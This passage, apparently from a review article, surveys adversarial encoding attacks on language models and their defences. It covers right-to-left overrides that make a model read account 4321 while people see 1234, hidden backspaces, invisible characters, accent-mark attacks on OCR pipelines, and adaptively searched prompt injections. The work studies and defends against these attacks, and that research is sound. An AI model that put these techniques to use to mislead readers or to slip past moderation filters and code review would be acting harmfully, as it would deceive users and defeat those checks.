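2. The override raises the level to 1 and makes the algorithm treat everything after it as right-to-left letters, including digits.
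3. The algorithm then ignores the override itself, which has no visible shape.
4. The program reverses the run on level 1, and the reader sees 1234.

The attacker does not have to close the override, because it ends automatically with the paragraph.

Numbers in genuine Hebrew text do not get reversed like this. If the attacker had used a right-to-left embedding, which only marks a passage as right-to-left, the algorithm would have recognised 4321 as a number and raised it to level 2. The program would then have reversed it twice, restoring its original order.

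| Stored after "account" | Level of the digits | Reversals | Reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4321 | 0 | 0 | 4321 |
| Right-to-left embedding, 4321 | 2 | 2 | 4321 |
| Right-to-left override, 4321 | 1 | 1 | 1234 |

The model's French translation was "Envoyer de l'argent au compte 4321". The model had received the digits 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order and copied them correctly. All four are among the best-trained tokens in any vocabulary, so a better vocabulary would not fix the problem. The model's reading also agrees with the standard. The Unicode Consortium says that direction controls affect only the display, and that programs should ignore them when they compare text or interpret numbers. A banking program that followed this advice would also pay account 4321.

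A token for the override could help, but only when the model copies text for someone to look at. Boucher notes that models commonly discard isolated direction controls, which they often receive as unknown tokens. If the translation model had instead copied the override along with the digits, the French sentence would have displayed 1234. An assistant that fills in a payment form would still enter 4321.

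Numbers are an especially good target because digits in any order form a valid number, so 4321 doesn't look wrong to a model or a reader of its output the way a reversed word does. The attacker can also use orders other than a full reversal. Boucher describes an algorithm that nests direction controls to store a text of n characters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different orders that all look the same when displayed. A four-digit account number can therefore be stored in 8 ways, and the word "technology" in 512.

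### Deleted text that stays in memory

Deletion attacks leave the model with a similar problem. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives the example of "I do not", five backspaces, and "authorise this". Five backspaces would leave a stray "d" on the screen, but with seven, software that carries out the backspaces displays "I authorise this".

The words "do not" are still in memory, and a token for the backspace would not remove them. If a cleaning step strips out the backspaces, the model receives "I do not authorise this", a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the one on screen. However, Boucher found that deletion leaves visible traces in most web browsers, which makes it harder to hide than reordering.

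### Why no vocabulary can fix this

The same reasoning applies to every lossless tokenizer. A tokenizer T is lossless if a decoder D can always recover the exact stored string s from its tokens T(s), so that D(T(s)) = s. Byte-level BPE is lossless if no normalizer changes the text first. The input encodings of ByT5 and CANINE are also lossless.

Now take two strings, a and b, and suppose that they produce the same tokens. The decoder can turn one sequence of tokens into only one string, so a and b must be the same:

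if T(a) = T(b), then a = D(T(a)) = D(T(b)) = b

Two different strings therefore always produce different tokens, even if they look identical on screen. The proof does not depend on the vocabulary's size, how the tokenizer splits words or what text it was trained on, so improving these cannot change the result.

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues set out what a defence would have to achieve. If v(s) is what a reader sees when a computer displays s, the condition is roughly:

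if v(a) = v(b), then the model receives the same input for a and b

A lossless tokenizer breaks this condition whenever two different strings look alike. An attack can still fail, because a model can give the same answer to different inputs, as ByT5 usually did for text in capitals, but the tokenizer does not help it do so.

A tokenizer that uses [UNK] loses information, so the proof does not cover it. But the lost information is unrelated to how the text looks.

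| Two stored texts | Do they look the same? | Lossless tokenizer | Tokenizer with [UNK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234, and an override with 4321 | Yes | Different tokens | Different tokens |
| Latin a and Cyrillic а, both in the vocabulary | Yes | Different tokens | Different tokens |
| Two emoji missing from the vocabulary | No | Different tokens | Same token |
| Two invisible characters missing from the vocabulary | Yes | Different tokens | Same token |

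The last pair matches only by accident, and the match doesn't help as a defence. Adding a hidden character to a text still changes its tokens.

Deleting the direction controls, as BERT's cleaning step does, doesn't help either. An override followed by 4321 displays as 1234, but deleting the override leaves plain 4321, so the tokenizer still receives different text from the 1234 that a reader sees.

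For two texts that look the same to be treated the same, either a step before the tokenizer must convert them to one form or the model must learn that they are equivalent.

### Putting the repair inside the tokenizer

A tokenizer's normalizer can do the conversion, as XGLM's does with styled letters. The normalizer could also resolve direction controls, as Boucher recommends, turning the override with 4321 into 1234. Both versions of the sentence would then produce the same tokens.

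This conversion would work, but it would not depend on the vocabulary, so it would protect ByT5 and a word-list model from 2014 equally well. Enlarging the vocabulary alone does not fix the problem.

The conversion also makes the tokenizer lossy, so the model cannot recover the text as it was stored in memory. Some tasks depend on the stored order. Boucher gives the example of a short Python program that appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. Direction controls make a return statement look like part of a comment, but Python follows the stored order, so the function returns before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100.

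A model that reviews code needs to read what Python will run. If its tokenizer had converted the program to display order, the model would see the same harmless comment as a human reviewer and miss the attack. A moderation filter, however, needs the text in display order because it should judge the message people will read. A tokenizer has no information about which job the model is doing, which is a good reason to leave the choice to the application around it.

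### Could a model learn the direction rules?

A lossless tokenizer at least preserves both the override and the digits, so a model that had learned the display rules could work out that a reader sees 1234. If a cleaning step had removed the override, no model could do this, because the input would be identical to a 4321 written without one.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* that many large models kept notable performance even after the researchers shuffled the letters inside nearly every word. A model can often recognise a shuffled word because few words contain exactly those letters. But the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 have 24 possible orders, all equally plausible as an account number, so the model would have to use the reordering rule to recover the original.

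Wen and colleagues came closer to testing this. They showed three OpenAI models 300 pieces of JavaScript code with accurate descriptions and asked whether each description matched. All three models answered every question correctly. The researchers then stored some or all of the code backwards inside an override, so that it still looked normal on screen. With the first fifth of the code reversed, two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 73 and 46 per cent. With all of it reversed, they scored 16 and 22 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 2 per cent.

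GPT-4o's low score may reflect caution rather than confusion. It answered "No" to nearly every altered program, including those with only invisible characters or look-alike letters, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a built-in check rejected the unusual characters. The correct answer was always "Yes", so the experiment cannot distinguish caution from misunderstanding. "No" is also a reasonable answer about JavaScript that would not run in its stored order. Still, a model that worked out the display order and judged the code by it would have answered "Yes", and these models from 2023 and 2024 mostly did not.

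In 2023, Boucher saw a similar failure in Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. When an override contained the reversed title of an encyclopedia article, the sources each chatbot cited changed completely. Zero-width characters between the letters changed them by only 18 to 37 per cent.

Part of the difficulty may be reversal itself. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tested building each token's spelling into its embedding. An 816-million-parameter model trained this way counted letters better than the ordinary version, but both scored zero at writing words backwards. Asked to reverse "wheat", for instance, the models wrote "wheat". They are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, so the result mainly shows that knowing a word's letters does not automatically enable a model to reorder them.

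*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) proves that C-RASP, a formal language researchers use to model what transformers can compute, cannot express copying a sequence backwards when tokens may repeat, as digits often do in account numbers. But the proof only rules out a single method that works for every length, so a model could still learn to reverse four digits, and a model that can run code could reverse a much longer number.

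Larger models have trouble with order too. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that even powerful models often failed to restore scrambled Chinese idioms. That task is harder in one respect, because the model has to remember the idiom, while an override specifies exactly how to rearrange the text.

None of these experiments gave a model text containing an override and asked which digits a reader would see. Models are unlikely to learn the answer from ordinary training text, because overrides are rare and numbers in normal Hebrew or Arabic passages appear in their stored order. A model that learned from those passages may well read the account number as 4321. A leading model could probably work out the right answer if someone pointed out the override, but the victim of an attack does not know the override is there.

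## Does reading text as an image close the gap?

A person sees the right account number because the display software has already applied the direction controls. A model can see the same number if a program renders the text as an image and the model reads that image. Characters that don't change the image can't affect the model.

### How a picture removes the difference

A model that takes only an image of the text meets Boucher's condition for a defence, because two texts that look the same give it the same input. For example, 1234 and a right-to-left override followed by 4321 produce the same image. Even a badly trained model meets the condition, because it never receives the stored characters.

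A developer can build such a system in two ways. One is to put optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text, in front of an existing model. The model keeps its tokenizer and vocabulary. If a zero-width space is hidden inside "technology", the OCR program returns the ten plain letters, and the tokenizer produces its usual token for the word.

The other approach is to train a model that takes the picture directly. The software cuts the picture into small patches, and the model computes a vector for each patch, much as a text model does for each token. PIXEL, a 2023 model, learned English this way by redrawing hidden patches, whereas BERT was trained to guess hidden words.

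The guarantee applies only when the pictures match pixel for pixel, so it does not cover letters that look the same to a person but differ by a few pixels. It can also fail if the program that draws text for the model uses a different font from the reader's browser or handles a backspace differently, because the model then receives a different picture from the one the reader sees.

A picture also leaves out information that some tasks need. The Russian word сор, which means "litter", looks the same as the English word "cop" in most fonts. A system that receives only the picture has to infer the language from the surrounding words.

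### The OCR defence of 2021

*Bad Characters* proposed OCR as a "catch-all defense" and tested it on Fairseq's English-to-French model. The researchers reused the 500 attacked sentences they had already generated for each class of attack. For each sentence, a Python program applied the control characters, and a second program drew the result in a font called Unifont. Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine that the researchers had tuned to Unifont, then read the image, and its output went to the translation model.

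Boucher reports that reading text as an image stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks. It also greatly reduced the harm from most look-alike letters. This protection weakened as the number of look-alikes grew, because Tesseract misread them more often than ordinary letters.

The defence made translations of unaltered sentences slightly worse. The model's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, fell by 6.2 per cent. Tesseract sometimes misread these sentences, and the model then translated the misread text. Boucher expected the drop to be smaller with better OCR.

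OCR was only partly responsible for the three perfect results. It handled the invisible characters and look-alikes, but the Python program had already turned the override and 4321 into 1234 and removed the deleted letters before anything was drawn. A developer could add that Python step to an ordinary text model without using pictures.

The attacks were also easier to stop than a determined attacker's would be, because the team designed them against the undefended model. A search against the defended system might have found look-alike letters that Tesseract read even less reliably. It would not have helped where the attacked text produces exactly the same picture as the original, because Tesseract then receives the same input.

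### Five accent marks

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues searched for attacks on systems that read text as images. They used the same accent marks as in their attack on CANINE, because these marks change the image while leaving the letters readable.

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) had already shown that tiny changes to a picture of text could change the OCR output, and so change the results of any language software that relied on it. That attack required editing the picture, but an attacker who types a comment into a web form can only choose which characters the software draws. Accent marks give this attacker a cruder way to change the picture, and the font in the experiment could draw 73 of them.

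The researchers first targeted TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft. They counted the single-character edits separating its output from the text. The average was about 0 for ordinary sentences and 12 after the search had added five marks. Dropping the marks would account for at most five edits, so TrOCR must also have misread letters.

The researchers then put TrOCR in front of two text models, and separately attacked a version of Fairseq that translates directly from pictures.

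| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, then Fairseq (English to French) | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| TrOCR, then IBM's toxicity classifier | Correct labels, % | 87.6 | 31.8 | 63.7% |
| Visual Fairseq (German to English) | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |

The chrF score rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short sequences of characters match those in a reference translation.

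Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier's accuracy below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Accuracy could fall that low because the search looked for marks that made the right label less probable. With accents added, the classifier labelled "I didn't vandalize your user page, idiot" harmless and "Pic of the day Wednesday" toxic.

Removing the OCR step did not help much. The visual translation model lost nearly as large a share of its score as the model defended with OCR. The two translated different languages, so the small gap between them means little. CANINE lost more than either.

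The experiment did not test the same text models without OCR, so it doesn't show that reading text as an image makes a system more vulnerable to accents. In *TokSuite*, models with ordinary tokenizers also lost about 60 per cent of their accuracy when accents were added, though the task was different and there was no search for the worst positions. Reading text as an image doesn't seem to have changed this weakness much.

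### Can people read the marked text?

The attack matters only if people still understand the text, so Boucher and colleagues surveyed 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They discarded six identical, low-quality responses. The survey's advertisement did not mention accents.

In the first task, people retyped short sentences without the marks, and more than nine in ten got each sentence right. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub" or "John laid" for "John lay".

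In the second task, people marked which of 12 accented sentences were toxic. The OCR-defended classifier had labelled six correctly and six incorrectly. For each of the six it got wrong, between 93.8 and 99.0 per cent of people answered correctly. The lowest human score, 80.4 per cent, was for "this band sucks anyways", which the classifier got right. People could probably read that sentence easily but disagreed about whether it was toxic.

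This is good evidence that readers can understand the marked sentences, but no group read the same sentences without marks, so it can't show whether the marks caused any of the mistakes. The researchers also picked short, fairly mild sentences by hand. In the retyping task, they told people to use only standard English characters, which hinted that the marks did not matter, and the models had no such hint. The toxicity task is the fairer comparison because people got no instructions about accents.

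### Is marked text a fair test?

The OCR defence stopped attacks that leave the text looking unchanged. *Bad Characters* required a change that the reader would not notice. In 2023, Boucher and colleagues dropped that requirement and asked only that people could still read the text. Accent marks visibly change the text, so they do not test the 2021 guarantee, which did not cover getting the same answer from images that look different.

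Visible accents are a fair test of a moderation filter, since someone who posts abuse has no need to hide them. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), an earlier study of look-alike letters, people were "only mildly or not at all affected" by visual changes that sharply reduced the performance of language models. An attacker who wants a reader to approve a payment or trust a document has more reason to avoid visible changes, since five stray accents would look suspicious.

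The reading study also improved on earlier research, which rarely measured whether people could read an attacked text. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) points out that most researchers had relied on intuition, such as allowing only one or two changed letters per text. Counting changes is a poor substitute for testing readers, because five marks on the 18 letters of "Your house is ugly, too" are far more conspicuous than five in a long news sentence. The experiment still counted both as the same amount of change.

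The German test has another problem, because accents can change the meaning of German words. *Schon* means "already" and *schön* means "beautiful". If the search added the two dots to *schon*, a model that translated it as "beautiful" would have read it correctly, but the score would still have fallen. The survey used only English sentences, so it doesn't show how often this happened. This problem affects the English results much less.

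### Removing the marks

The main defence in *When Vision Fails* is to delete combining marks from the text before drawing it. The paper gives a rule that removes code points U+0300 to U+036F, and says deletion "fully mitigates" the attack. Where accents carry meaning, the fallback is to train the model on attacked examples.

That rule would stop the paper's attack, because all 73 marks were in that range. It is too narrow as a general defence. The range contains 112 code points, but Unicode has 256 combining marks spread over five parts, by the paper's count. Common accented letters such as ê also have their own code points, which the rule doesn't affect. A developer would have to cover these too, which would remove genuine accents from French and German.

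A system that reads pictures therefore still needs a step that handles code points. Developers also have to choose a font and size, which become part of the model's design, and split long texts across several pictures, where a badly placed cut can divide a word. The drawing software must support direction controls correctly, or it will bring back the reordering attack.

### Models that read pictures in 2025 and 2026

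Newer models that read text as pictures lose much less accuracy to typing errors than models that read tokens. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared PIXEL with BERT after training both on the same clean examples. With a typing-error rate of 40 per cent, BERT lost 20.4 per cent of its accuracy on film reviews, compared with 3.5 per cent for PIXEL. On entailment, BERT lost 23.7 per cent and PIXEL 7.2 per cent. The errors also made BERT's input almost 30 per cent longer, because misspelled words split into more tokens, while PIXEL's input became about 1 per cent shorter.

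Look-alike letters more closely resemble an encoding attack. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested them on a 477-million-parameter model that learned eight languages and reads and writes text as pictures. They compared it with GPT-2 and with MGPT-2, a model of GPT-2's size that they trained on the same text as MIXAR. In one task, the models answered simple questions about where people in a story had gone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

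| Chance of replacing each letter | GPT-2 | MGPT-2 | MIXAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| 5% | 35.8 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 23.0 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

MIXAR held up better than the other two under heavy attack, but it still lost almost half its correct answers when a tenth of the letters were replaced, a change that a person would barely have noticed in the image. The replacements were random, so searching for the most harmful ones would probably have done more damage.

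The likely reason is that the pictures were similar but not identical. MIXAR's main font lacks many foreign characters, and the software draws those in other fonts. Hu and colleagues trained the model almost entirely on text drawn in one font, and its performance also fell sharply on ordinary text in a font it had not seen. A developer could restore the guarantee for a particular pair of letters by choosing a font that draws both with the same pixels. For Cyrillic а and Latin a, that would have the same effect as replacing one with the other before tokenization.

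Some designs draw the text in pieces. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as a separate picture, which suits models that write one word at a time. It stores pictures of known tokens in advance to save time. But the display order of a text depends on the whole paragraph, so if an override reorders several words, the software has to work out their order before separating them.

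Reading text as an image also helps little when the letters themselves are in the wrong order. *See the Text* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both text and images, on 3,200 scrambled words. The model restored 10.94 per cent of them from ordinary text and 11.87 per cent from images. A version adapted to reading images restored 12.50 per cent.

### What it costs

Models that read text only as images are harder to train and usually less accurate on clean English. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, PIXEL scored 65.7 per cent on English entailment, compared with 76.8 for BERT. A small increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced PIXEL's successful training runs from nine in ten to none, while BERT succeeded every time. In longer runs, PIXEL typically reached its best result after 21 passes through the training data, compared with three for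 BERT.

A developer can avoid this by sending pictures to a large model that already accepts them. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) did so with ten models to protect against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to take control of the model. They converted the untrusted text into a picture because the models were less likely to obey instructions in that form. They did not test encoding attacks, but they measured how accurately the models could copy the text.

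On pages from one set of office and banking tasks, every model copied at least 97.2 per cent of words correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro copied all of them. This is a better baseline than Boucher's team had with Tesseract in 2021. The models did worse on strings containing digits, web addresses or an @ sign, where one wrong character can matter a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 92.7 per cent of these correctly and GPT-5.5 copied 97.3 per cent. Many errors were in long account numbers, where a model dropped a zero or repeated a group of digits. Drawing the text as an image would turn 4321 back into 1234, but the model might then misread a genuine 22-digit number that it would have copied perfectly as text.

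Programming suffered for the same reason. To edit a file, the models had to quote the existing code exactly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read code as images, the share of its edits that failed because it misquoted the code rose from 0.8 to 37.4 per cent. It often recovered by trying again, so the share of programming tasks it completed fell only from 66 to 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini's completion rate fell from 66 to 56 per cent, and Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65 per cent.

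Pictures raised the price of a complete task by between 26 and 55 per cent. A single page counted as about 700 tokens for the GPT models and 1,350 for the others, even when it contained a customer-service result of only 60 tokens. Full pages use tokens more efficiently. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) cites DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed to store text compactly as pictures, which recovered about 97 per cent of a document correctly using as few as a tenth of the tokens the text needed. The 3 per cent error rate may be acceptable for summarising a document, but it is too high for making payments.

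### Has anyone repeated the accent test?

No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 search on current models that read text as images. *See the Text* comes closest. It replaced letters with similar ones, including ê for e, at fixed rates of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, and compared the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL, which reads tokens, with a version adapted to read text as images. But it did not search for the few changes that would do the most harm.

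Prompt injections can succeed much more often when an automated search adapts them. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tried seven fixed prompt injections on pictures, and none worked on GPT-5.4 mini in the document test. After automated searches adapted the attacks, 17.8 per cent of cases succeeded.

High accuracy on clean pages doesn't show that a model can read altered text either. In 2023, TrOCR transcribed ordinary sentences almost perfectly, but adding five accents made it misread them. Today's models were trained on far more text and far more kinds of images, so they may well do better, but someone would have to run the search against them to find out.

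## Can training teach a model to read through the damage?

If Boucher's third premise is right, and unfamiliar tokens do harm because they were rare in training, different training might reduce the harm. Large models have already been trained on enormous amounts of badly typed and badly scanned text, and some can handle far heavier damage than the five changes per sentence in the 2021 experiments.

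### School mathematics with three hidden characters per letter

The strongest evidence comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who tested shuffled words as part of a larger study. They used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a model can rarely get one right by guessing.

In one test, every visible character in a problem, including spaces, was followed by one, two or three invisible characters. These were variation selectors, which normally determine which version of a symbol is displayed. With three per visible character, three quarters of the characters in the problem were noise. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

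| Model | No hidden characters | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

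DeepSeek-Reasoner's score of 70.6 per cent is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Boucher's argument, which implies that text so unlike the training data should be close to useless. But this resistance evidently doesn't come automatically with general ability, since Llama 3.1 70B was almost as good on clean problems and still failed nine times in ten with a single hidden character after each letter.

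Shuffled words, which keep all their letters, did less damage than misspelled ones. Qwen3-30B, without thinking, solved 71.6 per cent of problems when 30 per cent of the words had their letters in random order, and 40.7 per cent when all of them did. When each affected word instead had four typing errors (a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion), the figures were 48.2 and 1.1 per cent. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) studied the milder case in which only the inner letters move, and proposed that context distinguishes most of the few words that become identical, such as "form" and "from".

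The result for fully shuffled text did not hold up in longer problems, though. Adding an irrelevant opening passage cut Qwen3-30B's score from 40.7 to 1.4 per cent, whereas lighter shuffling did no more harm in longer problems than in short ones.

### An unusual split does little harm by itself

In the same study, Zhuo and colleagues separated two kinds of damage that usually occur together, added tokens and broken words. They left the text clean and changed only the splits, cutting each word at a random point and tokenizing the two halves separately. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 93.5 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6 to 93.2. With one token for every character, Qwen still scored 91.4 per cent and Llama 88.3.

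Large models can therefore join "te" and "chnology" quite well when nothing lies between them, unlike the translation model that wrote "la chnologie" in 2021. Broken words explain much of the damage in older and smaller models, but they are probably a minor problem for these two large models, so most of the harm must come from the inserted characters.

The variety of those characters also matters. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1 per cent when the noise was one selector repeated, and about 2 per cent when it was drawn from all 256. A single repeated character is presumably easier to recognise as noise, but an attacker has no reason to use only one.

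Visible noise could reduce accuracy even further. Adding one letter A after every character brought accuracy down to 3.2 per cent, lower than adding two did. The tokenizer often merged a single A with the letter beside it, so noise and text ended up in the same token. Forcing every character into its own token removed this anomaly.

### How the models recover the text

In some responses, the model visibly recovers the text by writing out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. Responses with a correct copy were more likely to reach the right answer. Llama 3.1 70B almost never wrote one unprompted. With one hidden character per letter, an instruction to remove the noise before solving the problem raised its score from 10.0 to 16.2 per cent, and a single worked example raised it to 50.8 per cent. With two hidden characters per letter, its score with the worked example was only 3.3 per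 cent.

The rest happens inside the model, where some attention heads attend mostly to the visible characters. They do not seem to follow an exact rule such as "skip every second character", because such a rule would work equally well at any length. When Zhuo and colleagues put increasingly long irrelevant passages before the problem, with one hidden character after each letter throughout, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4 per cent to 37.0, 28.9 and 5.2. A school problem is only a few sentences long, so accuracy on emails and web pages may be lower than the table shows.

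In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found specialised attention heads for scrambled words. These heads rely mainly on the word's form and less on its context.

### Why a few typing errors still matter

A model that can solve problems full of hidden characters can still be thrown off by a few wrong letters. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one character in a tenth of the words with one from a neighbouring key, and GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four sets of questions fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent. With high reasoning effort it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent, whereas thinking had made the Qwen3 models more resistant to a single hidden character. Fillers such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models.

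Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of attention that went to damaged tokens in four open models. Their results bear on Boucher's second premise more directly than the glitch-token study does. When 30 per cent of words had two neighbouring letters swapped, damaged tokens received 53 per cent of attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The damaged tokens' share of attention was often larger than their share of the prompt. Fillers always received less than 2.5 per cent of attention.

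Damaged words draw attention away from the rest of a sentence, much as Boucher expected unknown tokens to do. But forcing the models to attend less to unusual tokens lowered accuracy, by up to 31 percentage points in mathematics. The models were evidently still using the fragments to work out the intended word.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran clean and damaged versions of 100 mathematics problems through each model and copied parts of the clean run into the damaged one. Copying only the attention pattern lowered accuracy in all four models, though the drop in one could have been due to chance. Copying only the clean embeddings clearly improved accuracy in one model. Copying both recovered between 45 and 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in three models. The fourth, Qwen3.5-9B, had lost too little accuracy for a reliable estimate.

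Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content have to be repaired together, and that spelling correctors fail, as does asking the model to make the repair itself, because each method deals with only one of them. That explanation is doubtful for spelling correctors, because a corrector that restored the original words would give the model the original tokens and so repair both. Correctors more likely fail because they choose the wrong word.

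Some of the damage was probably beyond repair. Most of the failures in mathematics involved damaged numbers, and if 48 becomes 84, nothing in the number shows the mistake, as with the reversed account number. Zhuo and colleagues applied their typing errors and shuffles only to words made of English letters, so the numbers stayed intact. This explains some, but not all, of the difference between the two studies. On questions about physical common sense, where numbers matter much less, wrong keys still cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 89.2 to 72.5 per cent.

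### Are larger models more robust?

In the Qwen3 family, larger models consistently resisted noise better than smaller ones. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar trend in models that choose between fixed options: heavy typing errors changed 16.0 per cent of decisions in a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0 per cent in one with 9 billion. But *LANTERN* (2026) compared models from several families and found no clear link between size and resistance to typing errors.

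High accuracy on clean text doesn't reliably predict accuracy on damaged text either. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests of the 41 open models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), but typing errors lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The two models come from the same company and are about the same size, so the difference probably comes from their training.

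### Training on many ways of splitting a word

A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same string into tokens. "Gather" may have its own token, but it could also be split into "g" and "ather". A standard tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, so the model gets little training on the alternatives.

A method called StochasTok supplies that practice:

1. The tokenizer splits the training text in the usual way.
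2. A program picks one token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same letters.
3. It repeats this, sometimes splitting the new pieces again, until it has made a chosen number of splits.
4. The model trains on the result, with the same correct answer as before.

Training a model on randomly varied token splits leaves the text and the vocabulary unchanged, and the finished model costs no more to run. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested whether this makes models harder to confuse. They also found that a method that splits tokens into two pieces at a time cannot turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Their own method, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split a text with a given number of extra splits, including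 those with pieces that cross the usual token boundaries.

The main experiment fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94.0 per cent with the usual splits and 29.8 percentage points lower with random ones. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, at one extra split for every two tokens, its accuracy was 96.2 per cent with the usual splits and only 0.6 points lower with random ones.

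Random splits did far less harm to the large models in Zhuo and colleagues' study, even without such training. Those models were at least 30 times as large and were solving mathematics problems, where spelling hardly matters. The 29.8-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would handle an ordinary question.

Steger and colleagues then searched for the most harmful splits. For each question, the program tried small changes to the splits and kept the one that most increased this margin:

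margin = score of the best wrong answer − score of the right answer

The search repeated the process from there until it found no improvement or ran out of rounds. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 94 to 6.1 per cent, while the model trained with Uniform-K kept 69.6 per cent. The search still succeeded against the Uniform-K model on about a quarter of the questions.

Even without retraining, examples in the prompt helped a larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It answered 18.8 per cent of the attacked questions correctly after five solved examples with the usual splits, and up to 51.0 per cent when the examples had varied splits.

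The paper also gives a mathematical bound for a simplified transformer with one layer. If an attack changes k tokens, then:

change in the model's output ≤ C × √k

C in the bound depends on the size of the model's weights. Changing four times as many tokens can at most double the bound. The formula does not include how the model was trained, so it does not prove that training on varied splits helps. After such training, different splits of the same word produced more similar vectors inside the model, which is better evidence that it helps.

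All these attacks change the tokens without changing the text. An encoding attack changes the characters, and the service's tokenizer then splits the altered text. Training on varied splits prepares a model for the broken word, but not for the hidden character inside it or for a Cyrillic letter.

The benefit for altered characters looks uneven. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch on varied splits and tested it on the *TokSuite* questions with ordinary tokenization. Its score on questions with keyboard errors rose from 29 to 41 per cent, but its overall score fell slightly, from 37.5 to 36.2 per cent.

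### Training on noisy text

A more direct approach is to damage the training text. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tried this after measuring how much different kinds of noise disturb the tokens. Replacing 10 per cent of the characters changed the token sequence six to ten times as much as deleting 10 per cent of the words.

That comparison holds for equal rates of noise, and equal rates do not damage equal numbers of words. If each character has a 10 per cent chance of changing, a five-letter word has this chance of being hit at least once:

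1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

About four in ten such words are misspelled, compared with one in ten deleted. The gap is much smaller for single edits. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Altering more tokens does not necessarily remove more meaning. When the two kinds of edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edits moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as the character edits did.

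To measure the effect on a model's output, Tao and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to every possible next token after clean and noisy versions of the same text. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the list of probabilities for the clean text, Q is the list for the noisy text and M is the average of the two, then:

JS = ½ × Σ P log(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 if the lists are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no token in common. If a model has only two possible next tokens and noise swaps their probabilities, the divergence is about 0.3 when the original probabilities are 87 and 13 per cent, and about 0.17 when they are 78 and 22 per cent.

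Nine models received extra training on text with character noise, which changed only their upper layers. The average divergence produced by replacing 10 per cent of characters then fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

This does not necessarily mean that the models learned to read misspelled words. Training on text with missing words also cut the divergence from character noise to 0.17, even though that text contained no added misspellings. A model could lower its divergence by relying less on the exact wording, or by becoming less certain of its predictions in general.

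Task accuracy improved less consistently. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two Qwen2.5 models after fine-tuning on clean or noisy text.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning text | No noise | 10% of characters | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topics | Clean | 67 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
| | Noisy | 68 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
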